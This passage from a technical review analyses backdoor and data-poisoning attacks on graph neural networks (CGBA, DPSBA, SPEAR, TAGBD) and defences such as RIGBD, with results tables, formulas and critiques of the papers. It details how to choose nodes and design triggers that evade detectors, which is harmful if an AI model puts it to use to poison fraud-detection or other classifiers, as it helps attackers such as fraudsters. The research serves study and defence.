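| Typical malicious account | Malicious (correct) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Borderline malicious account | Malicious (correct) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The attacker would need about 20 typical malicious accounts to match the effect of one falsely labelled account, but fewer than two borderline ones. This is why clean-label attackers prefer borderline accounts.

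Leaving labels correct can also make the trigger too weak at test time. Suppose the model adds up evidence and flags an account when the total is positive. Ann's genuine features contribute −3, so the trigger has to contribute more than 3. If the attacker falsely labels accounts like Ann's, the model can't fit those labels until the trigger has that much weight. A correctly labelled malicious account might already have a total of +1, so the model can fit its label without using the trigger. If the trigger contributes only 1, Ann's total is −2 and the attack fails.

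Zhang and colleagues report in their 2026 clean-label paper that existing graph backdoors generally fail when the attacker cannot change labels. Their attack combines a rule for choosing nodes with a generator that targets the model's "inner prediction logic", meaning what the model bases its predictions on.

*Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CGBA, also reports results for two older attacks that write random values into a node's features. The attack with correct labels had an average success rate of 73% on Cora, 50% on CiteSeer and 57% on Pubmed over four GNN architectures. The attack with false labels averaged 90%, 87% and 51%. Correct labels therefore seem to lower the success rate by 17 points on Cora and 37 on CiteSeer, but not on Pubmed. However, the labels may not explain all of the difference, because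 the attack with false labels also puts its trigger in the most important features.

### CGBA: a feature trigger on uncertain nodes

CGBA tries to recover the lost strength by choosing its nodes and its trigger more carefully:

1. The attacker trains a two-layer GCN on the clean data and scores every node in the target class by

$$-(p_t + \beta \cdot \deg(v))$$

   where $p_t$ is the probability that the GCN gives the target class, $\deg(v)$ is the node's number of links and $\beta$ is 0.01. The attacker poisons the nodes with the highest scores. An account with a probability of 0.40 and 5 friends scores −0.45, and one with 0.30 and 40 friends scores −0.70. The attacker would take the first, even though the model is less sure of the second, because changing a well-connected account affects more of its neighbours.

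2. GraphLIME, a method for explaining GNN predictions, estimates how much each feature matters. The attacker averages these estimates over the poisoned nodes and keeps the top 5% of features, about 70 on Cora and 25 on Pubmed.

3. A small network learns one set of values for those features. Its main loss rewards values that make the GCN more confident in the target class. Two further terms reward similarity to the node's neighbours and to its original features.

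4. The attacker writes the same values into every poisoned node before training and into every target node afterwards.

As printed, each similarity term is a threshold minus a similarity, without the cut-off at zero that UGBA uses, so the threshold would have no effect on training. But Xia and colleagues report that changing the thresholds changes the success rate, so their code probably includes a cut-off.

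On Pubmed, increasing the weight of the term for similarity to neighbours unexpectedly made the attack more successful while the weight was small. Xia and colleagues suggest that the neighbours of target-class nodes mostly belong to the target class too, so resembling them makes a node look more typical of it. In that case, the same change improves both concealment and success, which can't happen when the poisoned nodes come from other classes. At large weights, the term interfered with the main loss and success fell. Limiting how much a node's features could change also weakened the attack.

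The table shows attack success rates with no defence, with Prune, and with Isolate, which also isolates the nodes joined by dissimilar links. UGBA and GTA use false labels. The node counts follow from the paper's poisoning rates of 2% on Cora and CiteSeer and 1% on Pubmed.

| Dataset | Nodes poisoned by CGBA | CGBA | UGBA | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 38 | 98.9 / 97.3 / 98.6% | 92.6 / 91.1 / 90.0% | 44.4 / 21.1 / 35.0% |
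| CiteSeer | 47 | 99.2 / 98.9 / 98.3% | 94.5 / 85.0 / 91.1% | 44.4 / 35.1 / 6.7% |
| Pubmed | 138 | 96.7 / 96.6 / 95.6% | 89.7 / 83.9 / 89.4% | 54.4 / 37.8 / 12.7% |

By these figures, an attack loses nothing by leaving labels correct. But GTA is suspiciously weak here, since it reached about 90% on Cora in Dai and colleagues' tests with ten poisoned nodes. Xia and colleagues also write that CGBA's success rose under defence on Cora and Pubmed, but their table shows small falls.

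The CGBA paper describes its budget as low, but it is three to four times what Dai and colleagues allowed UGBA on Cora (10 nodes) and Pubmed (40 nodes). On Pubmed, CGBA reached 96.94% with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 69 nodes. All the poisoned nodes must come from one class. An average class in Cora's training set has about 270 nodes, so CGBA poisons about one in seven nodes in the class.

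Surviving Prune is weak evidence of robustness for an attack that adds no links. Cutting a node's links may even strengthen its trigger by removing neighbours that dilute the trigger's effect. Xia and colleagues didn't test outlier detection, which would be a more relevant check.

It is also unclear how much of CGBA's success comes from the backdoor. The attacker designs the trigger to push a clean model towards the target class, so it might work without any poisoning, as Chen and colleagues' trigger node did. Xia and colleagues report only clean accuracy for unpoisoned models, not how often these models misclassify nodes with triggers. Poisoning more nodes increased CGBA's success, so the poisoning accounts for some of it.

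### Rare motifs, common motifs and correct labels

*Stealthy Yet Effective* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of trigger and label affects success and concealment in graph classification. Two of the triggers were motifs, small subgraphs such as triangles that recur across a dataset. "Motif" uses the least frequent motif as the trigger, and "Motif-S" uses the most frequent.

They measured concealment with SIGNET, a detector that gives each graph an anomaly score. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random backdoored graph gets a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means perfect separation. The results below are for AIDS, a dataset of molecules.

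| Trigger | ASR, false labels | AUC, false labels | ASR, correct labels | AUC, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-B (SBA's random subgraph) | 85.38% | 98.08% | 37.11% | 61.03% |
| LIA (rewires unimportant nodes) | 85.49% | 97.22% | 57.62% | 59.42% |
| GTA | 93.21% | 99.34% | 91.88% | 98.05% |
| Motif (rare) | 92.69% | 99.71% | 84.37% | 97.74% |
| Motif-S (common) | 56.08% | 89.43% | 1.80% | 71.88% |

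With false labels, switching from the rare motif to the common one lowered the AUC by 10 points and the success rate by 37 points. The common motif also occurs in clean graphs outside the target class, which weakens it just as ordinary feature values weaken a trigger. With correct labels, the common motif created effectively no backdoor, since its success rate of 1.80% was about the same as the clean model's error rate on AIDS (1.36%).

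Keeping labels correct lowered both attack success and detectability for all five triggers, but by very different amounts. ER-B's attack success fell by 48 points and it became hard to detect, while GTA's fell by about one point and it remained almost perfectly detectable. Correct labels therefore do little to conceal an attack when the trigger itself is conspicuous.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower AUC to the agreement between each graph and its label. But SIGNET is an unsupervised detector, so it presumably doesn't use the labels. A more likely reason is that an attacker who keeps labels correct can use only graphs in the target class, where the triggers may be harder for SIGNET to detect.

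Graph-level triggers are also conspicuous because the graphs are small. If M of a graph's N nodes belong to the trigger, the graph's average feature value moves M/N of the way towards the trigger's average. For example, if ordinary nodes average 2 and trigger nodes average 6, a four-node trigger moves the graph's average from 2 to 3 in an AIDS molecule of average size (15.7 nodes), but only to 2.4 in a PROTEINS graph of average size (39 nodes). Wang and colleagues use this shift to argue that in-distribution triggers are harder to achieve for whole graphs than for nodes.

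An attacker can also use a trigger already in the data. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses naturally occurring nodes in the training graphs as triggers, without changing their features or the graph structure. Such a node would presumably have to be rare outside the target class, or it would fail for the same reason as the common motif.

### DPSBA: in-distribution triggers with correct labels

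Wang and colleagues designed DPSBA to combine the success of the rare motif with the concealment of the common one. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker picks the target-class graphs in which a surrogate model has the least confidence.
2. In each graph, the attacker takes the best-connected nodes, removes each in turn, and notes how much the surrogate's output changes. The trigger replaces the four nodes that matter most.
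3. One network generates the trigger's links and another generates its features, starting from the nodes that the trigger replaces.
4. The generators train against two discriminators, one for unusual structure and one for unusual features. This is the same kind of contest that DPGBA uses for single nodes. The attacker also updates the surrogate as the triggers change.

The table gives success rates and AUCs with a GCN as the victim model. GTA and Motif-S use false labels here, while DPSBA uses correct ones.

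| Dataset | DPSBA, ASR / AUC | GTA, ASR / AUC | Motif-S, ASR / AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 73.93 / 60.11% | 73.16 / 78.20% | 48.56 / 64.72% |
| AIDS | 94.76 / 72.65% | 93.21 / 99.34% | 56.08 / 89.43% |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 98.37 / 68.96% | 99.35 / 100.00% | 59.24 / 69.23% |
| ENZYMES | 96.67 / 66.11% | 95.33 / 71.20% | 15.21 / 66.22% |

DPSBA has a success rate within two points of GTA's and is harder to detect on every dataset. Better design therefore improved concealment without reducing success, at least compared with these attacks.

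The same conflict appears within DPSBA, where concealment reduced success much more on PROTEINS than on AIDS. Removing the discriminators raised the success rate on PROTEINS from 73.93% to 90.88% and the AUC from 60.11% to 90.23%. On AIDS, success rose by about 5 points and AUC by 21. Giving the discriminators more weight lowered both measures, and enlarging the trigger from three nodes to six raised both.

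The AUC also depends on the detector. On AIDS, OCGIN reached 86.52%, SIGNET 72.65% and GLocalKD 31.46%. Wang and colleagues count GLocalKD's score as a failure to detect the triggers, but an AUC that far below 50% means that the detector usually rated backdoored graphs as more normal than clean ones. A defender who realised this could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of 68.54%.

The paper also gives a mathematical bound on detection:

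$$\text{AUC} \ge \frac{1 + TV}{2}$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean and backdoored distributions give to any set of graphs. Wang and colleagues say this holds for any detector, but GLocalKD's 31.46% shows that it can't, since the right-hand side is never below 50%. It does hold for the best possible detector. A low AUC from SIGNET therefore doesn't prove that the two distributions are close, only that SIGNET couldn't separate them well.

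DPSBA poisons 5% of the training graphs, which is a large share of the target class because Wang and colleagues chose the smallest class as the target. On AIDS, it is 50 of about 200 target-class graphs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of such graphs could limit the attack. In one test, a defender used SIGNET to discard the most anomalous 5% of the AIDS training graphs, and DPSBA's success barely fell. The defender discarded as many graphs as the attacker had poisoned, but a detector with an AUC of 73% would miss many of the poisoned ones.

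### SPEAR: a few features and no new links

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, attack node classification. They argue that the link between trigger and node is the weak point of earlier attacks, because many defences find or remove it. SPEAR instead changes a few features of each poisoned node, but still gives the node a false label.

To choose the nodes, the attacker trains a GCN, sorts the unlabelled nodes by predicted class, and takes those with the most uncertain predictions in each class. Ding and colleagues reason that a confidently classified node has strong features, which compete with the trigger. But SPEAR uses false labels, so this competition could also help the attack by making the model rely on the trigger. Ding and colleagues found that uncertain nodes worked better than random ones, but didn't test confident ones.

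To choose the features, the attacker estimates how much each one helps the model across the whole dataset. The importance of feature $m$ is

$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{m\}} \binom{|D|-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left(r(S \cup \{m\}) - r(S)\right)$$

where $D$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a subset without $m$, and $r(S)$ is how well the model predicts when it has only the features in $S$. The formula averages the improvement from adding $m$ over all the subsets it could join.

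Suppose a dataset has two features, web links and photos. Web links alone improve the prediction by 0.4, photos alone by 0.1, and both together by 0.6. Web links add 0.4 when they come first and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 when they come second, so their importance is the average, 0.45. Photos add 0.1 when they come first and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when they come second, so their importance is 0.15. With a budget of one feature, the attacker would change web links. Real datasets have too many subsets of features to try them all, so an attacker has to estimate the average from a sample.

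The limit is five features or 2% of them, whichever is larger, which is about 29 on Cora, 10 on Pubmed and 5 on OGB-arxiv. The attacker can also exclude features that would be hard to change, such as a bank customer's credit record.

A generator then computes the change for each node from the surrogate's representation of its neighbourhood. Without the neighbourhood information, attack success fell by 22.47 points on Cora but 1.14 on OGB-arxiv. Another loss term is supposed to keep the altered features similar to the originals. Its printed sign is wrong, because minimising it would make the features less similar, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

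The table gives attack success rates without a defence and against Prune, outlier detection (OD) and RIGBD. RIGBD drops links at random and looks for nodes whose predictions change.

| Dataset | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.1 / 97.4 / 0.0 / 29.3% | 95.7 / 17.0 / 94.8 / 0.0% | 98.9 / 97.8 / 96.3 / 91.6% |
| Pubmed | 93.2 / 91.0 / 20.8 / 0.0% | 95.6 / 64.3 / 92.0 / 0.0% | 95.0 / 96.7 / 92.0 / 95.3% |
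| OGB-arxiv | 97.4 / 94.8 / 10.3 / 0.0% | 94.7 / 0.0 / 92.8 / 0.0% | 97.0 / 98.7 / 88.9 / 96.2% |

UGBA again does badly against OD and DPGBA against Prune. Only SPEAR remains effective against all three defences on every dataset. SPEAR's lowest result is against OD on OGB-arxiv, which makes sense because an outlier detector might notice changes to a node's features.

However, Ding and colleagues tuned SPEAR separately for each defence. On OGB-arxiv, the weight of the similarity loss was 0.1 for an undefended GCN, 5 for Prune and RIGBD, and 15 for OD. They also poisoned 0.5% of the training nodes when testing with no defence or with Prune, but 1% with OD and RIGBD. The four figures in a cell therefore come from several versions of the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the defence would have to choose one version, and the paper doesn't test any single version against all the defences.

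If these percentages refer to the whole training graph, SPEAR poisoned about 680 to 1,350 nodes on OGB-arxiv, compared with 160 for UGBA in Dai and colleagues' tests. But in a separate experiment, apparently without a defence, SPEAR succeeded at least 89% of the time on both Pubmed and OGB-arxiv with a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or about 8 nodes on Pubmed and 68 on OGB-arxiv. The paper doesn't report whether SPEAR would still work against OD or RIGBD at that rate.

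### TAGBD: overwriting or appending text

An attacker can't always directly edit the features used in SPEAR's experiments. On OGB-arxiv, a paper's 128 features come from the words of its title and abstract, so changing one word would usually alter most of them, and an attacker may have no way to change exactly five.

TAGBD, the attack in *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, edits the text instead. After choosing uncertain nodes, the attacker does the following:

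1. A surrogate GNN computes a representation of each chosen node, which includes information about its neighbours.
2. A generator turns this into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and a pretrained decoder turns the embedding into words.
3. The attacker either overwrites the node's original text with the new words or appends them to it.
4. The attacker gives the node the target class as its label, and an encoder converts the final text back into features for training.

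The generator is trained to make the attack succeed on poisoned nodes, keep predictions normal on clean nodes, and keep the new text similar to the old. The default budget is 1% of the unlabelled training nodes. Overwriting came close to 100% success with 20 poisoned nodes on Pubmed and 200 on OGB-arxiv. Appending needed more nodes to reach similar rates.

These are the success rates with no defence, Prune and OD:

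| Dataset | Overwriting | Appending |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100.00 / 100.00 / 100.00% | 99.63 / 99.37 / 95.20% |
| Pubmed | 99.59 / 99.85 / 99.85% | 98.59 / 98.90 / 97.92% |
| OGB-arxiv | 99.52 / 99.96 / 99.73% | 96.47 / 97.70 / 81.61% |

Appending is weaker because the original text remains and competes with the trigger. The paper compares how natural the texts look using perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each next word. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 100 equally likely words. With Sonar, TAGBD's default text model, the poisoned Cora texts had a perplexity of 175.23 after overwriting and 95.45 after appending. On OGB-arxiv, the values were 124.2 and 101.8.

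Appending therefore gives up a little success for more natural text. Overwriting produces less natural text but evaded OD completely, whereas OD reduced appending's success by 15 points on OGB-arxiv. The paper doesn't explain this, but natural-looking text can evidently produce features that a detector flags as unusual.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a person would notice the trigger. Overwriting with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, produced a jumble of words with a perplexity of 211.73. Text from GTR-T5, a more capable model, scored 341.62, so by this measure it would be less natural than the jumble. Sonar's results aren't convincing either. In one published example, the overwritten abstract keeps repeating a clause about "the elimination of algorithms". In another version of the same abstract, the appended passage is a long, barely grammatical sentence about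 metaphors and theoretical knowledge. A moderator would probably notice something odd in either.

The appended text can be long. The success rate levelled off once the trigger reached about 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the length of an average Cora text (138 words). The default limit was 512 tokens, several times that length. Appending only 32 to 64 tokens was clearly less effective, so an attacker who wants to add one inconspicuous phrase would have to accept a lower success rate.

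Making the text more natural did not always weaken the attack. On OGB-arxiv, removing the similarity loss made the text less natural, raising perplexity under overwriting from 124.2 to 228.6, and also lowered the success rate slightly, from 99.7% to 98.2%. The pattern was the same under appending. This may be because the decoder reproduces ordinary embeddings more faithfully than extreme ones.

The clean accuracy figures cast some doubt on the comparison between TAGBD and other attacks. After poisoning with TAGBD, clean accuracy rose from 77.82% to 86.72% on Cora and from 81.56% to 93.05% on Pubmed. Poisoning 1% of the nodes shouldn't improve a model by 9 to 11 points, so the TAGBD models were probably trained or tested differently from the others.

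### Traces removed and traces moved

CGBA leaves all labels correct and adds no links, but it does leave a trace in the features. On Pubmed, 138 nodes in one class have the same values in the same 25 or so features. A defender might find them by searching each class for repeated blocks of values, although the original features could also contain such repeats. DPGBA and UGBA avoid this particular pattern by making a separate trigger for each node.

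DPSBA removes the false labels but only reduces the structural trace, and OCGIN still detects its poisoned graphs on AIDS with an AUC of 86.52%. DPSBA also concentrates the triggers in the target class. Of 20 random AIDS training graphs from that class, about five would contain triggers, compared with one in 20 from the whole training set, though a defender would still need some way to recognise them.

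SPEAR avoids suspicious links and fake accounts, but it still uses false labels. On OGB-arxiv, its 680 to 1,350 poisoned nodes would account for about 5% to 9% of all labels. The audit of 50 labels described earlier would have a 91% to 99% chance of finding at least one false label, compared with about 44% for UGBA's 160 poisoned nodes. However, false labels on borderline nodes may be harder to recognise.

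TAGBD has the same problem with labels and moves the trigger into text that people can read. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* suggests that defenders check whether a node's text fits its neighbourhood. This check would probably catch overwritten text more easily than added text, because overwriting leaves none of the original.

CGBA, SPEAR and TAGBD, like ABARC, require the attacker to edit the target's own profile or posts. This suits a fraudster who wants a model to classify their own account as genuine, but it makes the attacks much less useful for getting a rival's account flagged.

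## Can a defender find a hidden trigger by its effect on predictions?

Pruning and outlier detection (OD) both check what a trigger looks like, so an attacker can train triggers to pass them. But the attack fails unless the trigger changes its node's prediction. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang et al., 2024, revised 2025) presents RIGBD, a defence that looks for this change. It deletes links at random, identifies the nodes whose predictions shift sharply, and trains a new model to resist their triggers. On OGB-arxiv, OD lowered the attack success rate of DPGBA only from 95.63% to 93.30%, while RIGBD lowered it to 0.00%.

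### Deleting links at random

The most direct test deletes one link at a time and records how a node's prediction changes. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers, deleting a trigger's link changed predictions far more than deleting a genuine one. But the test took 42.56 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten rounds of random deletion. It also failed when two links joined the trigger to the node, because each deletion left the other link in place.

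RIGBD deletes many links at once:

1. The defender trains a GNN on the poisoned graph, backdoor included, and records its prediction $p_i$ for every labelled node.
2. The defender deletes each link with probability $\beta$, normally 0.5, and records the new predictions.
3. The defender repeats step 2 $K$ times, starting from the full graph each time, and adds up the changes.

The score of node $v_i$ is

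$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}(p_i,\, p_i^k)$$

where $p_i^k$ is the prediction in round $k$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The score is zero when the two sets are equal. Zhang and colleagues call it "prediction variance", although it isn't a variance in the statistical sense.

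Suppose the model gives Ann a 95% chance of being malicious with the fake accounts attached and 5% without them. Each round that removes the trigger adds 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 2.65 to her score. With 20 rounds and half the links deleted in each, the trigger disappears about ten times, so Ann scores about 26.5. Ben has no trigger, and the model's estimate of his chance of being genuine drops only from 90% to 85%. Even if that happened in every round, he would score 0.22.

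Random deletion also works when a trigger has more than one link to its node, though less reliably. If $m$ links join them, a round removes all of them with probability $\beta^m$. For $K = 20$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Links between trigger and node | Average number of rounds that remove them all | Chance that no round does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 28% |

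Zhang and colleagues tested one and two links. An attacker could use more, but each extra link makes it more likely that pruning will detect a dissimilar pair. The defender could also delete more links per round. Setting $\beta = 0.7$ would remove all three links of a trigger in about seven of 20 rounds.

The model that computes these scores uses the GCN formula without the identity matrix $I$, so a node's representation comes only from its neighbours. In an ordinary GCN, deleting half of a node's links gives the node's own features more weight, which could change the prediction even for a clean node. When only the neighbours count, their average should stay roughly the same, because each neighbour is equally likely to be removed.

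If a round deletes all of a node's links, RIGBD restores them for that round. A poisoned node with no genuine links therefore never loses its trigger, and one with a single genuine link loses its trigger but keeps the genuine link in only about five rounds out of 20. An attacker could make detection harder by poisoning isolated nodes.

### From scores to a defended model

RIGBD ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target class. It then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats every node above those two as a suspect. If the labels run malicious, malicious, genuine, malicious, genuine, genuine, the first four nodes are suspects, including one with a genuine label.

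The defender doesn't need to know how many nodes the attacker poisoned. In a clean graph with several classes, two other labels usually appear quickly, so RIGBD flags few nodes. On clean versions of six datasets, RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The rule works less well when the target class is much larger than the others. Suppose 95% of accounts are genuine and a fraudster has chosen "genuine" as the target class. If the clean accounts come in random order after the poisoned ones, the defender would go through about 420 of them, on average, before reaching two malicious accounts in a row, and would wrongly treat most of those 420 as suspects.

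The defender then trains a new model $f$ to minimise

$$\sum_{v_i \in V_S} \log f(v_i)_{y_t}\ +\ \sum_{v_j \in V_L \setminus V_S} l\left(f(v_j),\, y_j\right)$$

where $V_S$ is the set of suspects, $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, and $f(v_i)_{y_t}$ is the probability that the model gives the target class. The second sum is ordinary training. The first falls as the model gives the suspects a lower probability of being in the target class. Their triggers remain attached, so the model can reduce this sum by treating the trigger as evidence against the target class.

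That could create a new weakness. If the target class is "malicious", a fraudster might attach the same trigger to a malicious account to make the defended model classify it as genuine. The attack success rate wouldn't reveal this, because it counts only nodes assigned to the target class. The results on Pubmed are consistent with this concern. Pubmed has three classes, so roughly a third of randomly chosen test nodes should belong to the target class, yet RIGBD's success rates there are 0.01% to 0.03%. Unless the test excluded nodes from the target class, the model must have misclassified nearly all of those nodes once they carried a trigger.

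### What the theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues support the method with three theorems, two of which concern clean nodes. They assume that a node's features depend on its label, that the features are independent of one another, and that no feature value exceeds a bound $B$. Under these assumptions, random deletion leaves the expected output of one GNN layer unchanged. The output in any single round probably stays close to that expectation too:

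$$P\left(\lVert h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i] \rVert \ge t\right) \le 2M \exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the output for node $v_i$ before any deletion, and $h_i^k$ is the output in round $k$. $M$ is the number of features, $d$ is the number of links the node still has, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a feature vector.

The bound shows that well-connected nodes are more stable, but it is too loose to guarantee much on these graphs. At $t = \rho B\sqrt{M}$, half the largest possible shift, the right-hand side is $2Me^{-d/2}$. OGB-arxiv has 128 features, so this drops below 100% only when a node has at least 12 links left. The average node has about 14 neighbours and keeps about seven when half its links are removed. The proof also assumes that every node has the same number of neighbours, and it covers one layer, while the experiments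 use two.

The third theorem assumes a single link and gives the expected number of rounds that remove a trigger, $K\beta$. It also assumes that the prediction changes greatly in each of these rounds. The theorems therefore assume that poisoned nodes react more strongly than clean ones, and the evidence for this comes from experiments.

### Results against in-distribution triggers

For DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, with 565 poisoned nodes and three nodes per trigger, the results were:

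| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.63% | 65.72% |
| OD | 93.30% | 65.47% |
| Prune | 90.47% | 65.53% |
| ABL | 52.56% | 63.88% |
| Randomised smoothing | 41.18% | 58.44% |
| RIGBD | 0.00% | 65.24% |

RIGBD did about as well against GTA and UGBA. Over all three attacks and six datasets, its highest attack success rate was 0.34%.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which comes from image classification, relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. The defender isolates the examples that the model fits earliest, then trains the model to unlearn them. ABL lowered GTA's success rate to between 11% and 20% on every dataset, but DPGBA still succeeded 86.72% of the time on Cora and about half the time on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. Models may learn ordinary-looking triggers more slowly, which would fit the conflict between success and concealment.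 This can't fully explain the results, because ABL reduced DPGBA's success rate to about 12% on two other datasets. The defender also has to guess how many examples to isolate, and isolating too many reduces clean accuracy.

On OGB-arxiv, RIGBD flagged about 511 of DPGBA's 565 poisoned nodes, a recall of 90.5%. It also flagged about 33 clean nodes, so 93.9% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned (its precision). Precision stayed above 90% across the six datasets and three attacks. Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 69.5% for GTA on Flickr, although they write that recall was always above 80%.

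RIGBD found a smaller share of GTA's triggers than of DPGBA's on all six datasets, even though GTA's are the easiest to find by their appearance. RIGBD's test depends on how strongly a trigger affects the prediction, and DPGBA's strengthening loss increases that effect.

### Removing the triggers is not enough

Even a model trained on clean data can react to a trigger. Zhang and colleagues removed all of DPGBA's triggers from the training graph, trained a GCN on what was left, and attached triggers to the test nodes. The attack still succeeded 34.72% of the time on Cora and 5.4% of the time on OGB-arxiv, compared with 14.29% and 2.5% for random guessing.

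This happens because DPGBA's triggers resemble the neighbours that members of the target class usually have. If malicious accounts tend to befriend one another, a clean model learns to associate such friends with malicious accounts. Fake accounts that imitate them will then make the model more likely to classify Ann as malicious without any poisoning, much as Chen and colleagues' single trigger node did. Cleaning the training data alone can't prevent this. On Cora, part of DPGBA's success therefore doesn't come from the backdoor.

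RIGBD's training step matters even more when detection is poor. In one run on OGB-arxiv, Zhang and colleagues deleted only 10% of the links and used two rounds, which found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes (about 98). Removing those nodes and training normally left an attack success rate of around 80%. Training against them instead reduced the rate to 1.86%, although the other 467 poisoned nodes kept their false labels.

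Chance seems a better explanation for which nodes the defence found than Zhang and colleagues' claim that it finds the most effective triggers first. With these settings, a given link has a 19% chance of disappearing at least once, close to the 17.4% recall. The 98 nodes were probably close to a random sample, and training against them worked because all the triggers affect the model in much the same way. DPGBA's strengthening loss encourages this similarity. Planting several unrelated kinds of trigger might limit how far the training carries over to triggers the defence missed.

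### Smaller budgets and smaller triggers

Poisoning fewer nodes did not protect the attack from detection. The table shows results for DPGBA at the smallest and largest budgets Zhang and colleagues tested, and at the budget with the lowest recall.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | Success, no defence | Success, RIGBD | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 87.82% | 0.05% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
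| Cora | 160 | 99.13% | 0.10% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Pubmed | 20 | 90.73% | 0.01% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Pubmed | 240 | 97.46% | 0.01% | 66.2% | 95.8% |
| Pubmed | 320 | 98.07% | 0.02% | 83.0% | 88.2% |

RIGBD found nine of ten poisoned nodes on Cora. It scores every labelled node separately, so a small attack budget doesn't hide the poisoned nodes from it, though a small budget does help against an auditor who rechecks only a sample of labels. RIGBD also works against a large budget. With 160 poisoned nodes on Cora, it raised accuracy from 80.00% to 84.07%, recovering some of what the false labels had taken away.

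Shrinking the trigger to one node also failed to defeat RIGBD. On four datasets, UGBA with one-node triggers succeeded between 85% and 95% of the time without a defence, but at most 0.44% of the time against RIGBD. RIGBD's recall ranged from 83.9% on Cora to 98.7% on CiteSeer.

These recall figures are puzzling because the detector as described should not pick up the features of a one-node trigger. It has two layers and ignores a node's own features, so information must travel exactly two links to reach the node. A lone trigger node is one link away and has no other neighbours, so its features never reach it. Either the code differs from the printed formula or the model reacts to the extra link itself.

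### Deleting or merging without looking for the trigger

RIGBD uses random deletion only to test for a trigger, and its final model uses the full graph. Randomised smoothing uses random deletion as the defence. The model takes a majority vote over many copies of the graph, each with random parts deleted, as in the earlier experiment against SBA.

Deleting links also removes genuine ones, which lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues deleted 50%, 70% and 80% of the links in OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's success rate was 41%, 33% and 23%, and clean accuracy fell to 58%, 57% and 54%. The success rates are close to the share of trigger links that survive, as would be expected if the model had classified only one copy of the graph. With 80% deletion, a trigger is present in only a fifth of the copies and should rarely win a vote over many of them, so the baseline may have used too few copies to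 show how well the method can work.

Smoothing can also support a certified defence, with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. RIGBD is an empirical defence. It works against the attacks it was tested on, but a new attack might get around it. Zhang and colleagues note that certified defences often perform worse in practice because their assumptions are hard to meet.

A short calculation shows what such a guarantee could look like. If $r$ links join a trigger to the rest of the graph, a share $\beta^r$ of the copies lose all of them, and in those copies the model votes as if there were no trigger. In the worst case, every other copy votes for the attacker's class. The original prediction still wins if its lead over the runner-up, as a share of the votes without a trigger, is more than

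$$\frac{1 - \beta^r}{\beta^r}$$

With half the links deleted, there is no guarantee against even one trigger link, because it would require an impossible lead of more than 100%. With 80% deleted, the required lead is 25% for one link, 56% for two and 95% for three, and no lead is large enough for four. The guarantee covers only a limited number of links added at test time. It holds however many nodes the attacker poisoned, but it means only that the trigger won't change the prediction, and false labels may already have made that prediction wrong. A guarantee stated as an attack budget would also have to cover the effect of the poisoned nodes on training.

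Some platforms already shrink their graphs to save memory during training. Zhu and colleagues tested whether this also weakens backdoors. Coarsening merges groups of nearby nodes into one, averages their features and gives the merged node the group's most common label. Sparsification keeps the nodes but deletes some links. The table shows UGBA's success rate averaged over three GNN architectures, with clean accuracy in brackets. The attack poisoned 5% of nodes, a far larger budget than UGBA's original one.

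| Dataset | Full graph | Coarsened to 50% of nodes | Coarsened to 30% of nodes | Sparsified to 70% of links | Sparsified to 30% of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 93% (85%) | 50% (81%) | 36% (75%) | 91% (85%) | 75% (82%) |
| Pubmed | 83% (86%) | 57% (85%) | 57% (84%) | 77% (85%) | 58% (85%) |
| OGB-arxiv | 73% (64%) | 46% (61%) | 28% (61%) | 90% (61%) | 48% (55%) |

Averaged across architectures, coarsening weakened UGBA on every dataset, whereas Prune barely affected it. The attack still succeeded far more often than random guessing would, and the effect of coarsening varied widely between architectures. When coarsening kept 70% of the nodes in OGB-arxiv, UGBA's success rate fell from 96% to 55% with GraphSAGE but only from 86% to 75% with a GCN.

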